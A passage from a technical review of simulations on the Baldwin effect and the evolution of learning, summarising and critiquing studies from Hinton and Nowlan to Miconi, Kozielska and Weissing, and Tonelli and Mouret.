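The formula for fitness takes away 0.019 points for each guess. An individual with *Q* plastic alleles and no 0s needs 2^*Q* guesses on average, so the penalty shrinks rapidly as the number of plastic alleles falls:

| Plastic alleles | Average guesses needed | Average fitness | Relative gain from replacing one ? with a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 48% |
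| 5 | 32 | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | none | 20 | – |

The figure of 7.9 includes individuals that run out of guesses. An individual with ten plastic alleles would have almost 50% more offspring if one of those alleles were a 1. When only one allele is plastic, replacing it with a 1 gives the individual the complete answer at birth but adds only 0.2%. In a population of 1,000, chance differences in who reproduces can easily outweigh such a small advantage. Hinton and Nowlan saw in their own results that there was "very little selective pressure" to fix the last few connections.

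Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, attributed the survival of the plastic alleles to genetic drift, which is random change in how common an allele is, and to hitchhiking, in which an allele spreads because it shares a genome with useful ones. Early in the simulation, so few individuals learn successfully that their ? alleles can spread through the population together with their 1s. Without mutation, once 1s disappear from the population at some position, they can never return.

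The individuals that keep learning are far from general learners. One with ten plastic alleles can learn 1,024 of the million possible networks, and one with five can learn 32. The 0s disappear because they are wrong, but each 1 that spreads also rules out every network that needs a 0 at that connection. If the correct network changed, most of these individuals could not learn the new one.

Fixing the last plastic alleles would remove even this limited ability. In the quadratic example, a system could have the right answer built in and still be able to learn, because the starting value and the learning rate were separate. In Hinton and Nowlan's code, the same gene either stores the setting or leaves it to learning, so complete assimilation, with all 20 alleles correct, leaves an individual no settings to learn. This loss follows from how they encoded the genome and doesn't have to hold for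 animals or other networks.

### Was learning necessary?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if an individual arose with all the correct genes, mating would break up the combination, so on average fewer than one of its children would inherit the full set. Maynard Smith repeated the argument, and most people accepted it for more than two decades.

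In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari checked the claim with a short calculation. Suppose that an individual with all *L* alleles correct mates with a random one, half of whose alleles are correct. If the child takes *i* genes from this mate, all of them are correct with probability 1/2^*i*. Every cutting point between the two parents' contributions is equally likely, so the chance of a correct child is

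$$\rho=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\frac{1}{2^{i}}\approx\frac{1}{L-1}$$

With 20 genes this is about 1 in 19. But the correct individual has a fitness of 20, so it becomes the first parent about 20 times per generation, and the second parent about as often. So it has about two correct children, and its genotype spreads quickly.

Santos and colleagues confirmed this in simulations without learning. With 1,000 individuals and equal numbers of 1s and 0s at the start, the correct genotype took over the whole population in 17.2% of runs, after 174 generations on average. They estimated that a population of about 10,170 would succeed almost every time. They concluded that evolution could solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without the Baldwin effect, but did not claim to have shown that the effect is unlikely in nature.

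The calculation depends heavily on how common the correct alleles are. Half of the alleles were correct in Maynard Smith's version of the argument and in the simulations by Santos and colleagues. Only a quarter were correct in Hinton and Nowlan's starting population, because a ? is no better than a 0 if learning is impossible. With a quarter, the same calculation gives the correct individual about 0.7 correct children, which agrees with Hinton and Nowlan's claim. The correct genotype is also much less likely to arise. About one random genome in a million is correct when half of the population's alleles are correct, but only one in a trillion is when a quarter are.

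Hinton and Nowlan also claimed that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as a whole new organism. Santos and colleagues estimated that about ten guesses are equivalent to one organism, since 1,000 learners with up to 1,000 guesses each did roughly as well as 100,000 organisms that could not learn. Learning is still worthwhile at that ratio if a guess takes far fewer resources than an organism. But the benefit depends on the number of guesses being well matched to the number of combinations. With 30 genes and the same limit of 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

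Fontanari and Santos, two of the three critics, then pointed out in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) that Hinton and Nowlan's results and the many replications showed only that selection favours learning. The 0s had disappeared, but the ?s had not, so the learned behaviour had not become innate. In one of their own runs with the original settings, every individual had a ? at the same position by generation 91, which made complete assimilation impossible.

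To measure assimilation itself, Fontanari and Santos ran between 100,000 and 100 million simulations for each setting, continuing each one until every individual had the correct genotype or this had become impossible. With Hinton and Nowlan's settings, the correct genotype spread to every individual in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimated the chance at roughly one in ten million. They got this estimate by extending a curve fitted to populations with more correct alleles, so only its rough size is reliable.

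By this measure, learning makes complete assimilation about a million times more likely. But in the population without learning, only a quarter of the alleles start out correct, and half are plastic alleles, which are useless without learning. If those plastic alleles are replaced by equal numbers of 1s and 0s, the earlier result of 17.2% applies. That is slightly better than the 16.7% with learning, and it took less than a tenth of the time. Learning helps greatly when plastic alleles are common and correct ones are scarce, but the simulations do not support a more general claim that learning populations evolve the answer faster.

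Even under the conditions that favour it, assimilation is not the usual result. In five out of six runs with learning, at least one correct allele disappeared and the population never reached the full innate solution.

### When learning gets in the way

The number of guesses allowed strongly affects these chances. With a limit of *G*, each guess lowers an individual's fitness by 19/*G* points. With *G* = 10, an individual with ten plastic alleles has only a 1% chance of success, so learning hardly helps anyone. With *G* = 100,000, almost every individual without a 0 succeeds, but one with a single plastic allele scores only 0.0004 points less than an individual born with the answer. Selection then barely favours the innate solution, and plastic alleles can take over by chance. Fontanari and Santos found that assimilation was most likely with about 2^(0.4*L*) guesses, which is 256 for 20 genes.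 Hinton and Nowlan's limit of 1,000 was therefore too high to show the Baldwin effect at its strongest.

Selection will not necessarily find this intermediate value. In a further experiment, Fontanari and Santos gave each individual an inherited limit between 1 and 2,000. Among the runs that ended with the innate solution, large limits were the most common, although smaller ones would have made that ending more likely. Selection favoured large limits because they reduce the fitness lost per guess. This is partly an artefact of the formula, which divides the number of guesses by the limit. Still, selection clearly reduced the fitness that individuals lost by learning, which weakened the pressure to make the behaviour innate.

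Learning also lowers the chance of assimilation when correct alleles are already common and plastic ones are rare. This is probably because learning removes the innate solution's advantage over nearly correct genotypes, an instance of Mayley's hiding effect. Without learning, an individual with the full answer has a fitness of 20 and everyone else has 1, so its genotype spreads quickly once it arises. With learning, an individual with one plastic allele and the rest correct has a fitness of 19.96 and competes almost as well.

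How much of this applies to animals depends on whether evolution ever faces a task where partial solutions are worth nothing. Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic, and accepted that the Baldwin effect would be of little interest to biologists who think partial solutions are usually worth something. Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist in nature.

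### Neural networks that evolve and learn

In most neural networks, partial solutions do have some value, and learning can improve on them step by step. Keesing and Stork evolved 200 networks that learned to recognise images of the first five letters of the alphabet (Fernando and colleagues describe them as digits). Each network had detectors for lines in four orientations at 49 positions in a small image. For each position and letter, the genes specified which orientation started with the strongest connection. Training then adjusted the connections, and a network's fitness was the number of letters it classified correctly afterwards.

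After 100 generations, networks from populations that learned performed much better at birth than networks from populations that did not. Training within one lifetime typically added only about 5% to their fitness. Keesing and Stork concluded that a network's performance depended more on its ancestors having learned than on its own learning. Selection on performance after training had mainly improved innate performance. The genes controlled the starting connections but not the learning rule, so selection could improve little else.

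The amount of training mattered for the same reason as the number of guesses in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. With 500 training presentations, all networks classified every letter correctly, so good genes gave no advantage. Populations in which each network received a random number of presentations between 0 and 40 evolved good innate performance faster than populations in which every network received 20. A network that receives little training has to rely on its genes, so even when every network can learn the task in 20 presentations, selection continues to favour those that need fewer. Varying the amount of training strengthened selection for good innate performance here, so it doesn't guarantee a better learner if the task stays the same.

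In *The rise and fall of learning*, Watson and Wiles (2002) let the ability to learn evolve as well. Their networks had to eat food and avoid toxins, each represented by a string of 1s and −1s. The string for food never changed, while the string for toxin changed every "day" of an individual's life. Genes specified the initial weights and the learning rate, and fitness depended on how much food and toxin an individual ate. Learning had no explicit penalty, but a high learning rate made a network overreact to each new toxin.

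The average learning rate first rose steeply, as individuals that could learn to recognise the food left more offspring. The rate fell sharply at around generation 100, when nearly the whole population could learn to recognise the food. The networks continued to eat as well as before, and their response to food before any learning improved. In this case evolution built in the behaviour and also reduced the ability to learn, as the quadratic model with noise predicts. A penalty on mistakes alone would not reduce the ability to learn.

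The learning rate settled between 0.025 and 0.15 instead of falling to zero, which Watson and Wiles attribute to mutation and the constantly changing toxins. They report that this leftover plasticity depends heavily on how parents are chosen. It is common when the number of offspring is proportional to fitness, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, but almost disappears under a form of tournament selection, in which individuals compete in small groups and the best one reproduces. Only rank matters in a tournament, so a very small advantage can count as much as a large one.

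An earlier study by French and Messinger, described by Watson and Wiles, also let plasticity evolve but put no penalty on learning. In that study, genetic progress stopped once individuals could learn the right behaviour. Both results fit Mayley's account, but Watson and Wiles had tuned their simulation to show the whole effect, choosing the lifetime and the threshold for eating so that only one or two of the best individuals in the first generation could learn the task. They also never changed the food late in a run, which would have shown how much of its ability to learn something new the population had lost.

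During the early rise in the learning rate, innate performance fell below the level expected from random weights. Watson and Wiles think that the small initial weights behind this poor performance helped the networks learn at this stage, because learning could adjust them more finely.

### Can genes store what a brain has learned?

All of these simulations let genes specify a network's connections fairly directly. Downing (2010), in *The Baldwin Effect in Developing Neural Networks*, argues that animals are different because they have far too few genes to specify every neuron or the strength of every connection, and their genes affect the brain only through a long process of development. If an animal learns by strengthening one connection, there may be no mutation that produces the same change in its descendants. In Mayley's terms, small steps in learning do not correspond to small steps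 in the genome.

Hinton and Nowlan had anticipated part of this objection. They gave each connection its own gene for simplicity, and argued that learning would still guide evolution if each gene influenced the probabilities of many connections. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that learning helps evolution search, but it doesn't show that evolution could eventually store the exact result of learning, which is what Downing doubts.

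He proposes that evolution may instead shift some of the work from learning to development. Animals can form new neurons and connections throughout life, so evolution could cause more of them to form before birth and fewer through experience. His simulation used 20 networks that sorted input patterns into groups. The genes determined how many neurons a network started with, along with general features of its wiring and learning. A network could also grow new neurons when it met a pattern that none of its neurons recognised. Fitness rose with sorting quality and fell with learning effort.

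In a typical run, the number of initial neurons first dropped, and the networks relied on growing new ones. After 20 to 25 generations, a combination of genes evolved that wired the initial neurons usefully, and their number rose again. Learning then consisted mainly of adjusting existing connections, and the effort spent on these adjustments increased slightly. The networks had inherited more of the structure they needed to learn the patterns, but what each neuron responded to still depended on experience.

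The shift was less pronounced in the averages over 20 runs, partly because some populations never found a suitable combination of genes. It also depended on the patterns. When they were very similar, a few neurons were enough and the second phase rarely occurred. When they were very different, a large initial number of neurons was an immediate advantage and the first phase did not appear. Downing's fitness formula also penalised growing new neurons about three times as heavily as adjusting connections, which encouraged the shift he observed. The model is useful mainly for showing that assimilation can apply to how much an animal has to learn without fixing any particular answer.

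### Fast learning with poor innate performance

The networks of Keesing and Stork and those of Watson and Wiles performed better at birth as they evolved. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) reports a case in which evolved networks learned much faster but seemed no better at birth than untrained ones. eLife published the paper in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint, with two reviews and before any revision. Princeton University, where both researchers work, has a patent pending on related technology.

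Their method, which they call evolutionary conditioning, is Baldwinian. Each network trains briefly on the task by gradient descent before it is scored, and the three best networks pass on the weights they had before training, with a little random noise.

The first task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and a genetic algorithm without learning both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolutionarily conditioned network balanced the pole for an average of 5.28 steps. An untrained network averaged 6.88 steps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

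Although the evolved network could not balance the pole, its behaviour suggests that evolution had encoded something about the task in its weights. When Midler and Vazquez gave it randomly chosen positions and speeds of the cart and pole, the overall distribution of its actions closely resembled that of the successful network from the genetic algorithm. It also pushed in the same direction as both successful networks more often than chance. Midler and Vazquez call this latent learning, but they did not report whether this network then learned to balance the pole faster than an untrained one.

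Midler and Vazquez measured learning speed on the second task, which was to associate items with their attributes. For example, a network given "canary" and "can" should answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The items form a hierarchy, with plants and animals at the top and groups such as birds and fish below. They evolved networks for 4,000 generations and trained each one for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The networks' error stayed flat or increased during evolution.

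They then trained networks from different generations until each exceeded 99% accuracy. A network without any evolution needed 1,597 epochs on average. The number fell steadily over the generations, reaching 148 by generation 4,000. The way the networks learned also changed. An ordinary network first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally the individual items. In late generations, the network's internal responses to the items were already well separated at every level and changed little during training.

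The tenfold reduction in training is a large effect, but it was measured on the task used for selection. Neither experiment includes a held-out task, or even new items and attributes within the same task. Across 4,000 generations, a direct line of ancestors had trained on exactly these data for a total of 400,000 epochs, although no descendant inherited the trained weights.

Midler and Vazquez acknowledge that something is easy to learn if the knowledge is already innate, but they reject this explanation because their networks did not perform well. Poor performance rules out a complete innate solution, but not a partial one. A network could have had nearly all of the solution to the semantic task built in and still answered wrongly because its last layer was badly set, just as the simulated robots may only have had to learn which way to run.

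The second reviewer suggests that evolution may have given the network roughly this kind of head start by making its internal responses to all the items more different from one another, without grouping the items into categories. Gradient descent would then only have to attach the right attributes to items the network could already tell apart, which is a much simpler problem. This would explain why the usual order of learning disappeared. The head start might also help the network learn any other set of attributes for the same items, and in that sense be more general than a stored answer. But a network that treats every item as equally distinct has no obvious way to use a few facts about one bird to predict what another bird is likely to do.

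It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from selection. The first reviewer asks for a comparison in which a network trains for a few steps, receives random noise and trains again, without selection. The noise could have sped up learning simply by making the weights larger, since networks of this type often learn slowly at first if their weights are very small. The initial weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would move a typical weight by about 0.6 (0.01 × √4000), far outside its original range. Copying networks with the same noise, but choosing the parents at random, would show how large this effect is.

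Midler and Vazquez also do not state clearly whether they measured the poor scores before or after the brief training. The second reviewer took the high error on the semantic task to be the error after 100 epochs, and asked how that could be consistent with near-perfect performance after 148. If this reading is correct, the result depends strongly on the amount of training per generation, as Keesing and Stork's work would suggest. The figure of 148 epochs also has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that Midler and Vazquez repeated the test from a single evolved network. If so, the standard deviation does not show how much separate evolutionary runs would differ.

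eLife's editors called the study useful but its evidence "incomplete", and said that it was unclear how far the models differed from earlier ones. The second reviewer considers the algorithm a rediscovery, very close to MAML and to a later version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop. The first reviewer finds it artificial to evolve networks on a single problem and recommends evolving them on an ensemble of tasks before testing how they learn a particular one.

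Some of the missing tests would be easy to add. One is to shuffle the attributes among the items. If the evolved network still learned just as fast, it could not be relying on a partly stored solution to the original task. If it lost its advantage, it would have had a hidden head start on that task, despite performing no better at birth than an untrained network. Another test is to train the network on items it has never encountered. If it also learned quickly about those, the improvement would extend beyond the original inputs.

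## Simulated evolution with many tasks

When the task never changes, selection does little to preserve an ability to learn anything else. An obvious remedy is to score every system on many different tasks, so that no single stored answer scores well. Simulations suggest that this can work, but varied tasks don't guarantee a general learner.

### Evolving a learning rule

Most of the single-task simulations evolved a network's starting weights. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) evolved the learning rule instead. Every network started with random weights between −1 and 1, so it could not inherit a solution in them.

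The networks were as simple as possible, with a few inputs connected directly to one output. The change in a connection's weight could depend only on four numbers: the activity of the input ($a_j$), the output ($o_i$), the correct output ($t_i$) and the current weight ($w_{ij}$). The genome specified how to combine them:

$$\Delta w_{ij}=k_0\,(k_1w_{ij}+k_2a_j+k_3o_i+k_4t_i+k_5w_{ij}a_j+k_6w_{ij}o_i+k_7w_{ij}t_i+k_8a_jo_i+k_9a_jt_i+k_{10}o_it_i)$$

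Thirty-five bits encoded the formula, with five for the overall scale $k_0$ and three for each of the other ten coefficients, which could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. A network applied the same formula to all its connections.

Chalmers prepared 30 yes-or-no tasks, such as reporting whether the fifth input is on or recognising one particular pattern of inputs. All were linearly separable, which means that a network of this kind can solve them by adding up its weighted inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. Each evolutionary run typically used 20 of the tasks for selection and kept the other ten for testing. A network went through the examples of a task ten times, adjusting its weights after each example. It was then scored on how close its outputs were to the correct ones, with a score of about 50% for guessing.

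The populations had 40 genomes and evolved for 1,000 generations. The first genomes scored between 40% and 60%. By the end, the best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3%, with a range from 79.2% to 98.3%. One of these runs produced

$$\Delta w_{ij}=4\,a_j\,(t_i-o_i)$$

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It changes a weight in proportion to the error, but only if the input was active. The rule scored 98.0%. A second run produced the delta rule with a smaller learning rate, and two more produced close variants. Chalmers estimated that about 20% of runs with similar settings produced the rule.

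Chance is unlikely to explain this. About one in 1.5 million of the possible genomes encodes some version of the delta rule, and a run evaluated at most 40,000 genomes, so a random search of that size would find the rule less than 3% of the time. But Chalmers deliberately chose a formula that could express the delta rule, so the experiment doesn't show that evolution would find a good learning rule without such help.

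Three other runs ended with identical coefficients for a different rule. Like the delta rule, it raises the weight of an active input when the correct answer is 1 and lowers it when the correct answer is 0, but it keeps changing the weight even after the output is right. It still scored between 92.9% and 94.3%, so an imperfect rule can be useful on many tasks.

On the ten held-out tasks, the best rules averaged 91.9%, nearly identical to their average on the tasks used for selection. But the held-out tasks belonged to the same family, and Chalmers scored each network on the examples it had just trained on. A task with five inputs has 32 possible input patterns. The network trained on only 12 of them, and Chalmers did not test it on the other 20. The result shows that the rules could fit new sets of examples, but not that they could generalise from those examples to new inputs.

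### How many tasks were enough

Chalmers then varied the number of tasks used for selection between 1 and 20, with ten runs for each number he tried. The score on these selection tasks stayed at around 90%, while the score on held-out tasks rose with the number of selection tasks. Rules evolved on one task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on held-out tasks, barely better than guessing. With two to nine selection tasks, the held-out score was above chance but clearly below the score on the selection tasks. With about ten, the two scores were nearly equal.

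A rule can be specific to one task even when the weights start at random and every connection follows the same formula. In one of Chalmers's tasks, for example, the correct output is 1 for only one of the 12 examples. A rule that lowers the weight of every active input will soon make the network answer 0 to everything, which scores about 92%. Chalmers lists seven other tasks with the same inputs, and the rule would average about 49% on those.

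Such a rule ignores the correct outputs. Its learning curve on the training task still looks like real learning, because the rule changes the weights during the network's lifetime and performance improves from chance to 92%. But the answer is already in the genome. Random starting weights prevent evolution from storing a solution in the weights, so it stores one in the learning rule instead. Chalmers described the rules that evolved on a single task as a developmental process for an innate ability, because they need a predictable series of events to produce the behaviour.

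The figure of ten tasks is specific to this simulation, where the tasks were small and closely related and the genome had only 35 bits. A larger genome might have room for a separate trick for each of ten tasks, and a broader family of tasks might require more than ten examples before a general rule becomes the easiest solution.

### Letting networks inherit their starting weights

In *Nurturing as Safe Exploration Promotes the Evolution of Generalized Supervised Learning*, Hoke (2017) repeated the experiment with 30 runs per condition and confirmed that rules evolved on more tasks did better on held-out tasks. He then added inherited starting weights, so that evolution could produce instincts, learning or a mixture of both.

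The genome contained a separate set of starting weights for each training task, and the network automatically started each task with the matching set. An inherited solution to one task therefore didn't interfere with the others. In principle, evolution could have solved all 20 tasks without any learning.

Hoke measured instinct by removing the learning rule and testing the inherited weights on the training tasks. He measured general learning ability by replacing the inherited weights with random ones and testing the learning rule on ten held-out tasks. With more training tasks, instincts became worse and general learning improved. The correlation between the number of tasks and the quality of instincts was −0.63 when only performance after learning counted, and −0.83 when mistakes during learning counted too. For general learning ability after training, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.42.

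Instincts probably declined more because of the size of the genome than because of any disadvantage of having them. The learning rule always took 35 bits, regardless of the number of tasks. The starting weights took three bits each, and 20 tasks required about 100 of them, or roughly 310 bits. With a mutation rate of 1% per bit, every new genome had about three random changes in its starting weights. A population of 40 would struggle to find and preserve good instincts for all 20 tasks. Dridi and Lehmann's model leads to a similar conclusion about animals, that learning becomes worthwhile when the list of correct responses is too long to inherit.

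Hoke was mainly interested in nurturing, meaning protecting the young from the consequences of their mistakes. In the nurturing condition, fitness depended only on performance after ten rounds of training. In the other condition, fitness was the average performance over the whole learning period and a final test. This is Mayley's distinction between posthumous and continual assessment.

When only the learning rule could evolve, penalising mistakes produced rules that learned faster, with no significant difference in how well they eventually solved held-out tasks. When the starting weights could also evolve, penalising mistakes produced better instincts but learning rules that did worse on held-out tasks. This is probably because a network with good starting weights has less left to learn, so selection does less to improve its learning rule.

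### The deceptive trap

In these experiments, slightly better learning rules scored slightly higher, so evolution could improve them gradually. This isn't always possible. Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009) argue in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* that evolution often improves fitness more easily at first by finding a fixed rule of thumb than by developing an ability to learn. If learning adds only a little to the score, the population is likely to settle on the fixed rule.

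Take an invented example with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. One arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.2. An animal makes 20 trips. The large reward is on the left for the first 16 trips and on the right for the last four. Three animals behave as follows:

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always goes left | 16.8 |
| Changes arms after any reward | 12.0 |
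| Starts on the left and changes arms only after a small reward | 19.2 |

The animal that changes arms after any reward has part of the ability to learn. Its behaviour depends on what has just happened, but it can't yet distinguish a large reward from a small one. It does much worse than the animal that always goes left, so if evolution has to pass through this stage to reach the successful learner, selection will remove the partial ability before the full one evolves.

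Lange and Sprekeler's bandit has a similar gap between never exploring and exploring enough. In the maze, however, the problem is that the learning mechanism reacts to experience in the wrong way. In both cases, an outer loop may fail to find learning even though it is the best strategy.

More variety can remove the advantage that a fixed rule has over a half-formed learner. If the large reward moves after ten trips instead of 16, the animal that always goes left and the one that changes arms every time both earn 12, while the successful learner still earns 19.2. Selection is more likely to settle on a fixed rule when one answer is usually right across the tasks, because systems can then score well without learning.

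Novelty search can avoid the trap by selecting individuals whose behaviour differs from that of earlier ones, regardless of their score. An animal that changes arms every time can then survive because its behaviour is new, and its descendants may evolve the missing part. The experimenter still uses the score to recognise a successful learner.

Risi and colleagues compared novelty search with selection by score in a T-maze where they could adjust how misleading the score was. Novelty search did significantly better because it encouraged adaptive behaviour. The networks could therefore learn, and selecting by score had steered evolution away from learning.

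Novelty search has its own weakness, because the experimenter must decide which differences in behaviour count. In the example, the successful learner goes left 17 times and then right three times. An animal with that sequence built in would look the same. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to observe each animal under several reward schedules. Novelty search could also spend a long time on behaviours that are new but useless if the range of possible behaviours were larger. A maze has few meaningfully different behaviours, so the search soon reaches those that involve learning.

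### Tasks that conflict

Another way to avoid the trap is to supply a working learning algorithm at the start. Fernando and colleagues did this in their simulations of the Baldwin effect, where every individual learned by gradient descent and evolution adjusted its starting weights and learning settings.

On the sine-wave tasks, evolution built in the shape that the waves shared, and individuals learned the particular wave. Each generation faced 25 waves, and each individual took five gradient steps on each wave. The result was about as good as MAML's, even though evolution used no outer gradient.

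The simulated cheetah alternated between running forwards and backwards, and these tasks conflict more sharply. Fernando and colleagues argue that complete genetic assimilation is impossible in this case because no fixed behaviour can do well in both directions. Each of the ten episodes lasted 3,000 time steps, with a gradient step every 40, so the cheetah had about 75 gradient steps to adapt.

On the same pair of tasks, the learning rate evolved to between 0.005 and 0.01 under Baldwinian inheritance, but fell to 0.00001 under Lamarckian inheritance, where learned weights carry over from one episode to the next. The lower rate allowed almost no learning, probably because the Lamarckian cheetahs ran only backwards, and anything they learned in a forward episode would have damaged that ability in the next.

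The discount factor, which determines how much an agent values later rewards, also evolved in opposite directions. It fell to 0.92 under Baldwinian inheritance and rose to 0.9999 under Lamarckian inheritance, the lower and upper limits the experimenters had set. At 0.92, the agent mainly values rewards within the next dozen or so steps, which probably helped it learn quickly which direction was earning rewards.

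These results come from two Baldwinian runs, two Lamarckian runs and one run without learning. One of the Baldwinian runs also evolved a mask that could switch off learning for individual weights, so there was only one run of each Baldwinian version. The difference in learning rates is large enough to take seriously, but there were too few runs to show how reliably it would recur.

A high learning rate is also poor evidence of a general ability to learn. Like the running robots of Finn and colleagues, the cheetah could inherit much of the skill and use fast learning mainly to choose a direction. Evolution also determined how strongly each of the cheetah's 12 possible actions turned its seven motors.

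The argument about assimilation holds for the cheetah because it gets no information about the required direction before it starts to move. If it could see an arrow pointing the right way, it could inherit the response "follow the arrow" and would have nothing to learn. Hoke's networks needed no such cue, because the program gave them the right starting weights for each task. Conflicting tasks rule out a complete innate solution only if the system can't tell which task it faces, or can't inherit a separate answer for each.

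### A withheld memory task

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, tested evolved networks on a task that differed from the training tasks. In each trial, a network received two signals in succession, each either 0 or 1, and then had to answer 0 or 1. It had to remember the first signal until the second arrived. Each task assigns one of the two answers to each of the four possible pairs of signals, so there are 16 possible tasks.

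The main withheld task was delayed match-to-sample, in which the network had to indicate whether the two signals were the same. Miconi also withheld the opposite task, indicating whether they differed, because a network could have evolved to solve it and then needed only to learn to reverse its answer. This left 14 training tasks.

These 14 are the linearly separable tasks, which a network can solve by comparing a weighted sum of the two signals with a threshold. This method can't determine whether the two signals are the same, so the withheld task is a harder test than most of the 16 would have been. When Miconi withheld easier tasks, the networks sometimes performed better on those than on the training tasks.

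Each network had 70 neurons, all connected to each other in both directions. The genome specified the starting weight of each connection and how much experience could change it. During a lifetime of 400 trials on one task, a learning rule modelled on the effects of dopamine in the brain adjusted the connections after each reward. Fitness depended only on the last 100 trials, so early mistakes had no penalty. Evolution ran for 1,000 generations, and Miconi repeated the experiment six times.

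The evolved networks learned the withheld task over their 400 trials, whereas networks from the first generation learned little. Miconi also replaced evolution with one very long lifetime, in which a network practised 1,000 tasks in succession and kept what it had learned. That network remained at chance on the withheld task. The learning rule alone was therefore not enough, and the networks also needed a suitable starting state.

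The networks also needed changeable connections. A recurrent network with fixed weights can still learn through its activity, as RL² does. Miconi tried this with a different withheld task, chosen because it was easier, but the evolved networks failed even on the training tasks. Doubling the number of neurons to 150 didn't help. He suggests that such small networks could not use their activity both to remember the signals within a trial and to work out the task over many trials.

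The networks' activity gives some idea of what evolution had built in. On the first trial of the withheld task, Miconi could already tell from an evolved network's activity whether the two signals were the same, but could not do so reliably with a network from the first generation. Over the next 400 trials, learning made this pattern of activity more stable around the time of the response.

So the network had inherited a way of representing the distinction it needed, but still had to learn to use it. This head start is fairly general, because a network that responds differently to each of the four pairs of signals can learn any of the 16 tasks by attaching an answer to each pair. It might have no advantage on a task with three signals, or one in which the right answer depends on earlier trials.

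Miconi says that such simple tasks arguably involve "learning to memorize" more than learning to learn, and that they have too few possible inputs to test generalisation within a task. The networks probably saw each pair of signals about 100 times in a lifetime. Their success is therefore good evidence that selection can produce an ability to learn an unfamiliar task from the same small family, but little evidence that it can produce fast learning from a few examples.

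### Lifespan and the rate of change

Variety can also come from a changing environment instead of a fixed list of tasks. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Magdalena Kozielska and Franz Weissing describe a model, first released in 2023, in which simulated animals choose between foods. Each food has a cue, such as a colour or smell, and the food's quality depends on how close that cue is to a peak value. The peak stays fixed during an animal's lifetime but can move between generations.

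Each of the 1,000 animals inherits a neural network of ten nodes, a learning rate and a number of learning episodes. The episodes take place at the start of its life. In each one, the animal samples one food, compares its quality with the network's prediction and uses the delta rule to correct four weights in the last layer. For the rest of its life, it repeatedly chooses from five foods the one with the highest predicted quality. Fitness depends on the total quality of the foods it eats, and each learning episode leaves less time for eating.

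Learning was less likely to evolve when the environment was relatively constant or life was short. Once learning had evolved, the strategy differed little whether the peak moved every generation or every 100 generations, but animals with shorter lives evolved fewer learning episodes and higher learning rates.

Lifespan matters because an episode takes up 2% of a life of 50 steps but only 0.2% of a life of 500 steps, so an animal with a short life has to stop sampling sooner and make more of each sample. The weak effect of environmental change is harder to explain, but it may arise because an animal can't know whether the peak has moved since its parents' time, and finding out takes about the same number of samples however rarely the peak moves.

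Other models give the rate of change a larger role. Complexity Science Hub's *Learning at the square root of environmental change* describes a mathematical model in which the best pace of learning depends on both the speed of environmental change and the lifespan. It predicts that small, short-lived organisms have memories well tuned to their environments, because learning makes up a larger share of their total costs than of an elephant's. The two models may not conflict. Kozielska and Weissing's animals never have to forget anything, since the peak doesn't move during their lives. The rate of change should matter more when old information becomes misleading within a lifetime.

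*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* adds social learning to Kozielska and Weissing's model. Animals can use what they find out for themselves, information from others or a mixture of both, and they inherit how much they rely on each. Evolution can then also change where an animal gets its information, which isn't captured by the number of learning episodes or the learning rate.

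Even in the original model, those two numbers do not fully measure learning ability. Kozielska and Weissing found that animals with longer learning periods did not always perform better, which indicates that some evolved networks learned more effectively than others. Only the last layer changes during life, so the inherited earlier layers determine what the animal can learn from its samples. The curve that relates cue to quality also changes only its position between generations, not its shape. The earlier layers can therefore evolve to suit that shape, so that the animal just has to find the peak, much as Fernando's networks just had to find the right sine wave.

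## Experiments that limit what can be inherited

Hoke's networks lost their instincts as the number of tasks grew, probably because the starting weights took up too much of the genome for selection to preserve them. If so, leaving less room in the genome for fixed behaviours might produce better learners. Researchers have tried this by describing the network in the genome through a few general rules, making the genome far smaller than the network, giving every connection the same learning rule, and lowering a network's fitness for each connection it has.

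### Encodings that favour regular networks

Tonelli and Mouret (2011), in *On the Relationships between Synaptic Plasticity and Generative Systems*, question whether T-maze experiments produce learners. The reward can be in only two places, and a successful animal's ancestors have met both. Evolution may therefore have built in two behaviours, and experience may only select between them.

In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (2013), Tonelli and Mouret evolved networks on only a few variants of their own task. The task was a simulated Skinner box (the cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards) that had four lights and four levers. For each light, one lever brought a reward and the others brought a punishment. Several lights could have the same rewarded lever, so there were 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of associations. Evolution used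 between one and seven of these sets. A network began each set with random values for its changeable connections, practised for 90 trials and was scored on how many lights it then answered correctly. After evolution, Tonelli and Mouret tested the best network on all 256 sets.

They compared three encodings, or ways of translating a genome into a network:

- A direct encoding specifies each connection separately and can produce any pattern.
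- A map-based encoding describes groups of identical neurons. It can connect each neuron in one group to its counterpart in another, or connect all of them to all of the others with equal strength.
- HNN, a simplified version of a method called HyperNEAT, calculates each connection from the positions of the two neurons. It tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns but allows exceptions.

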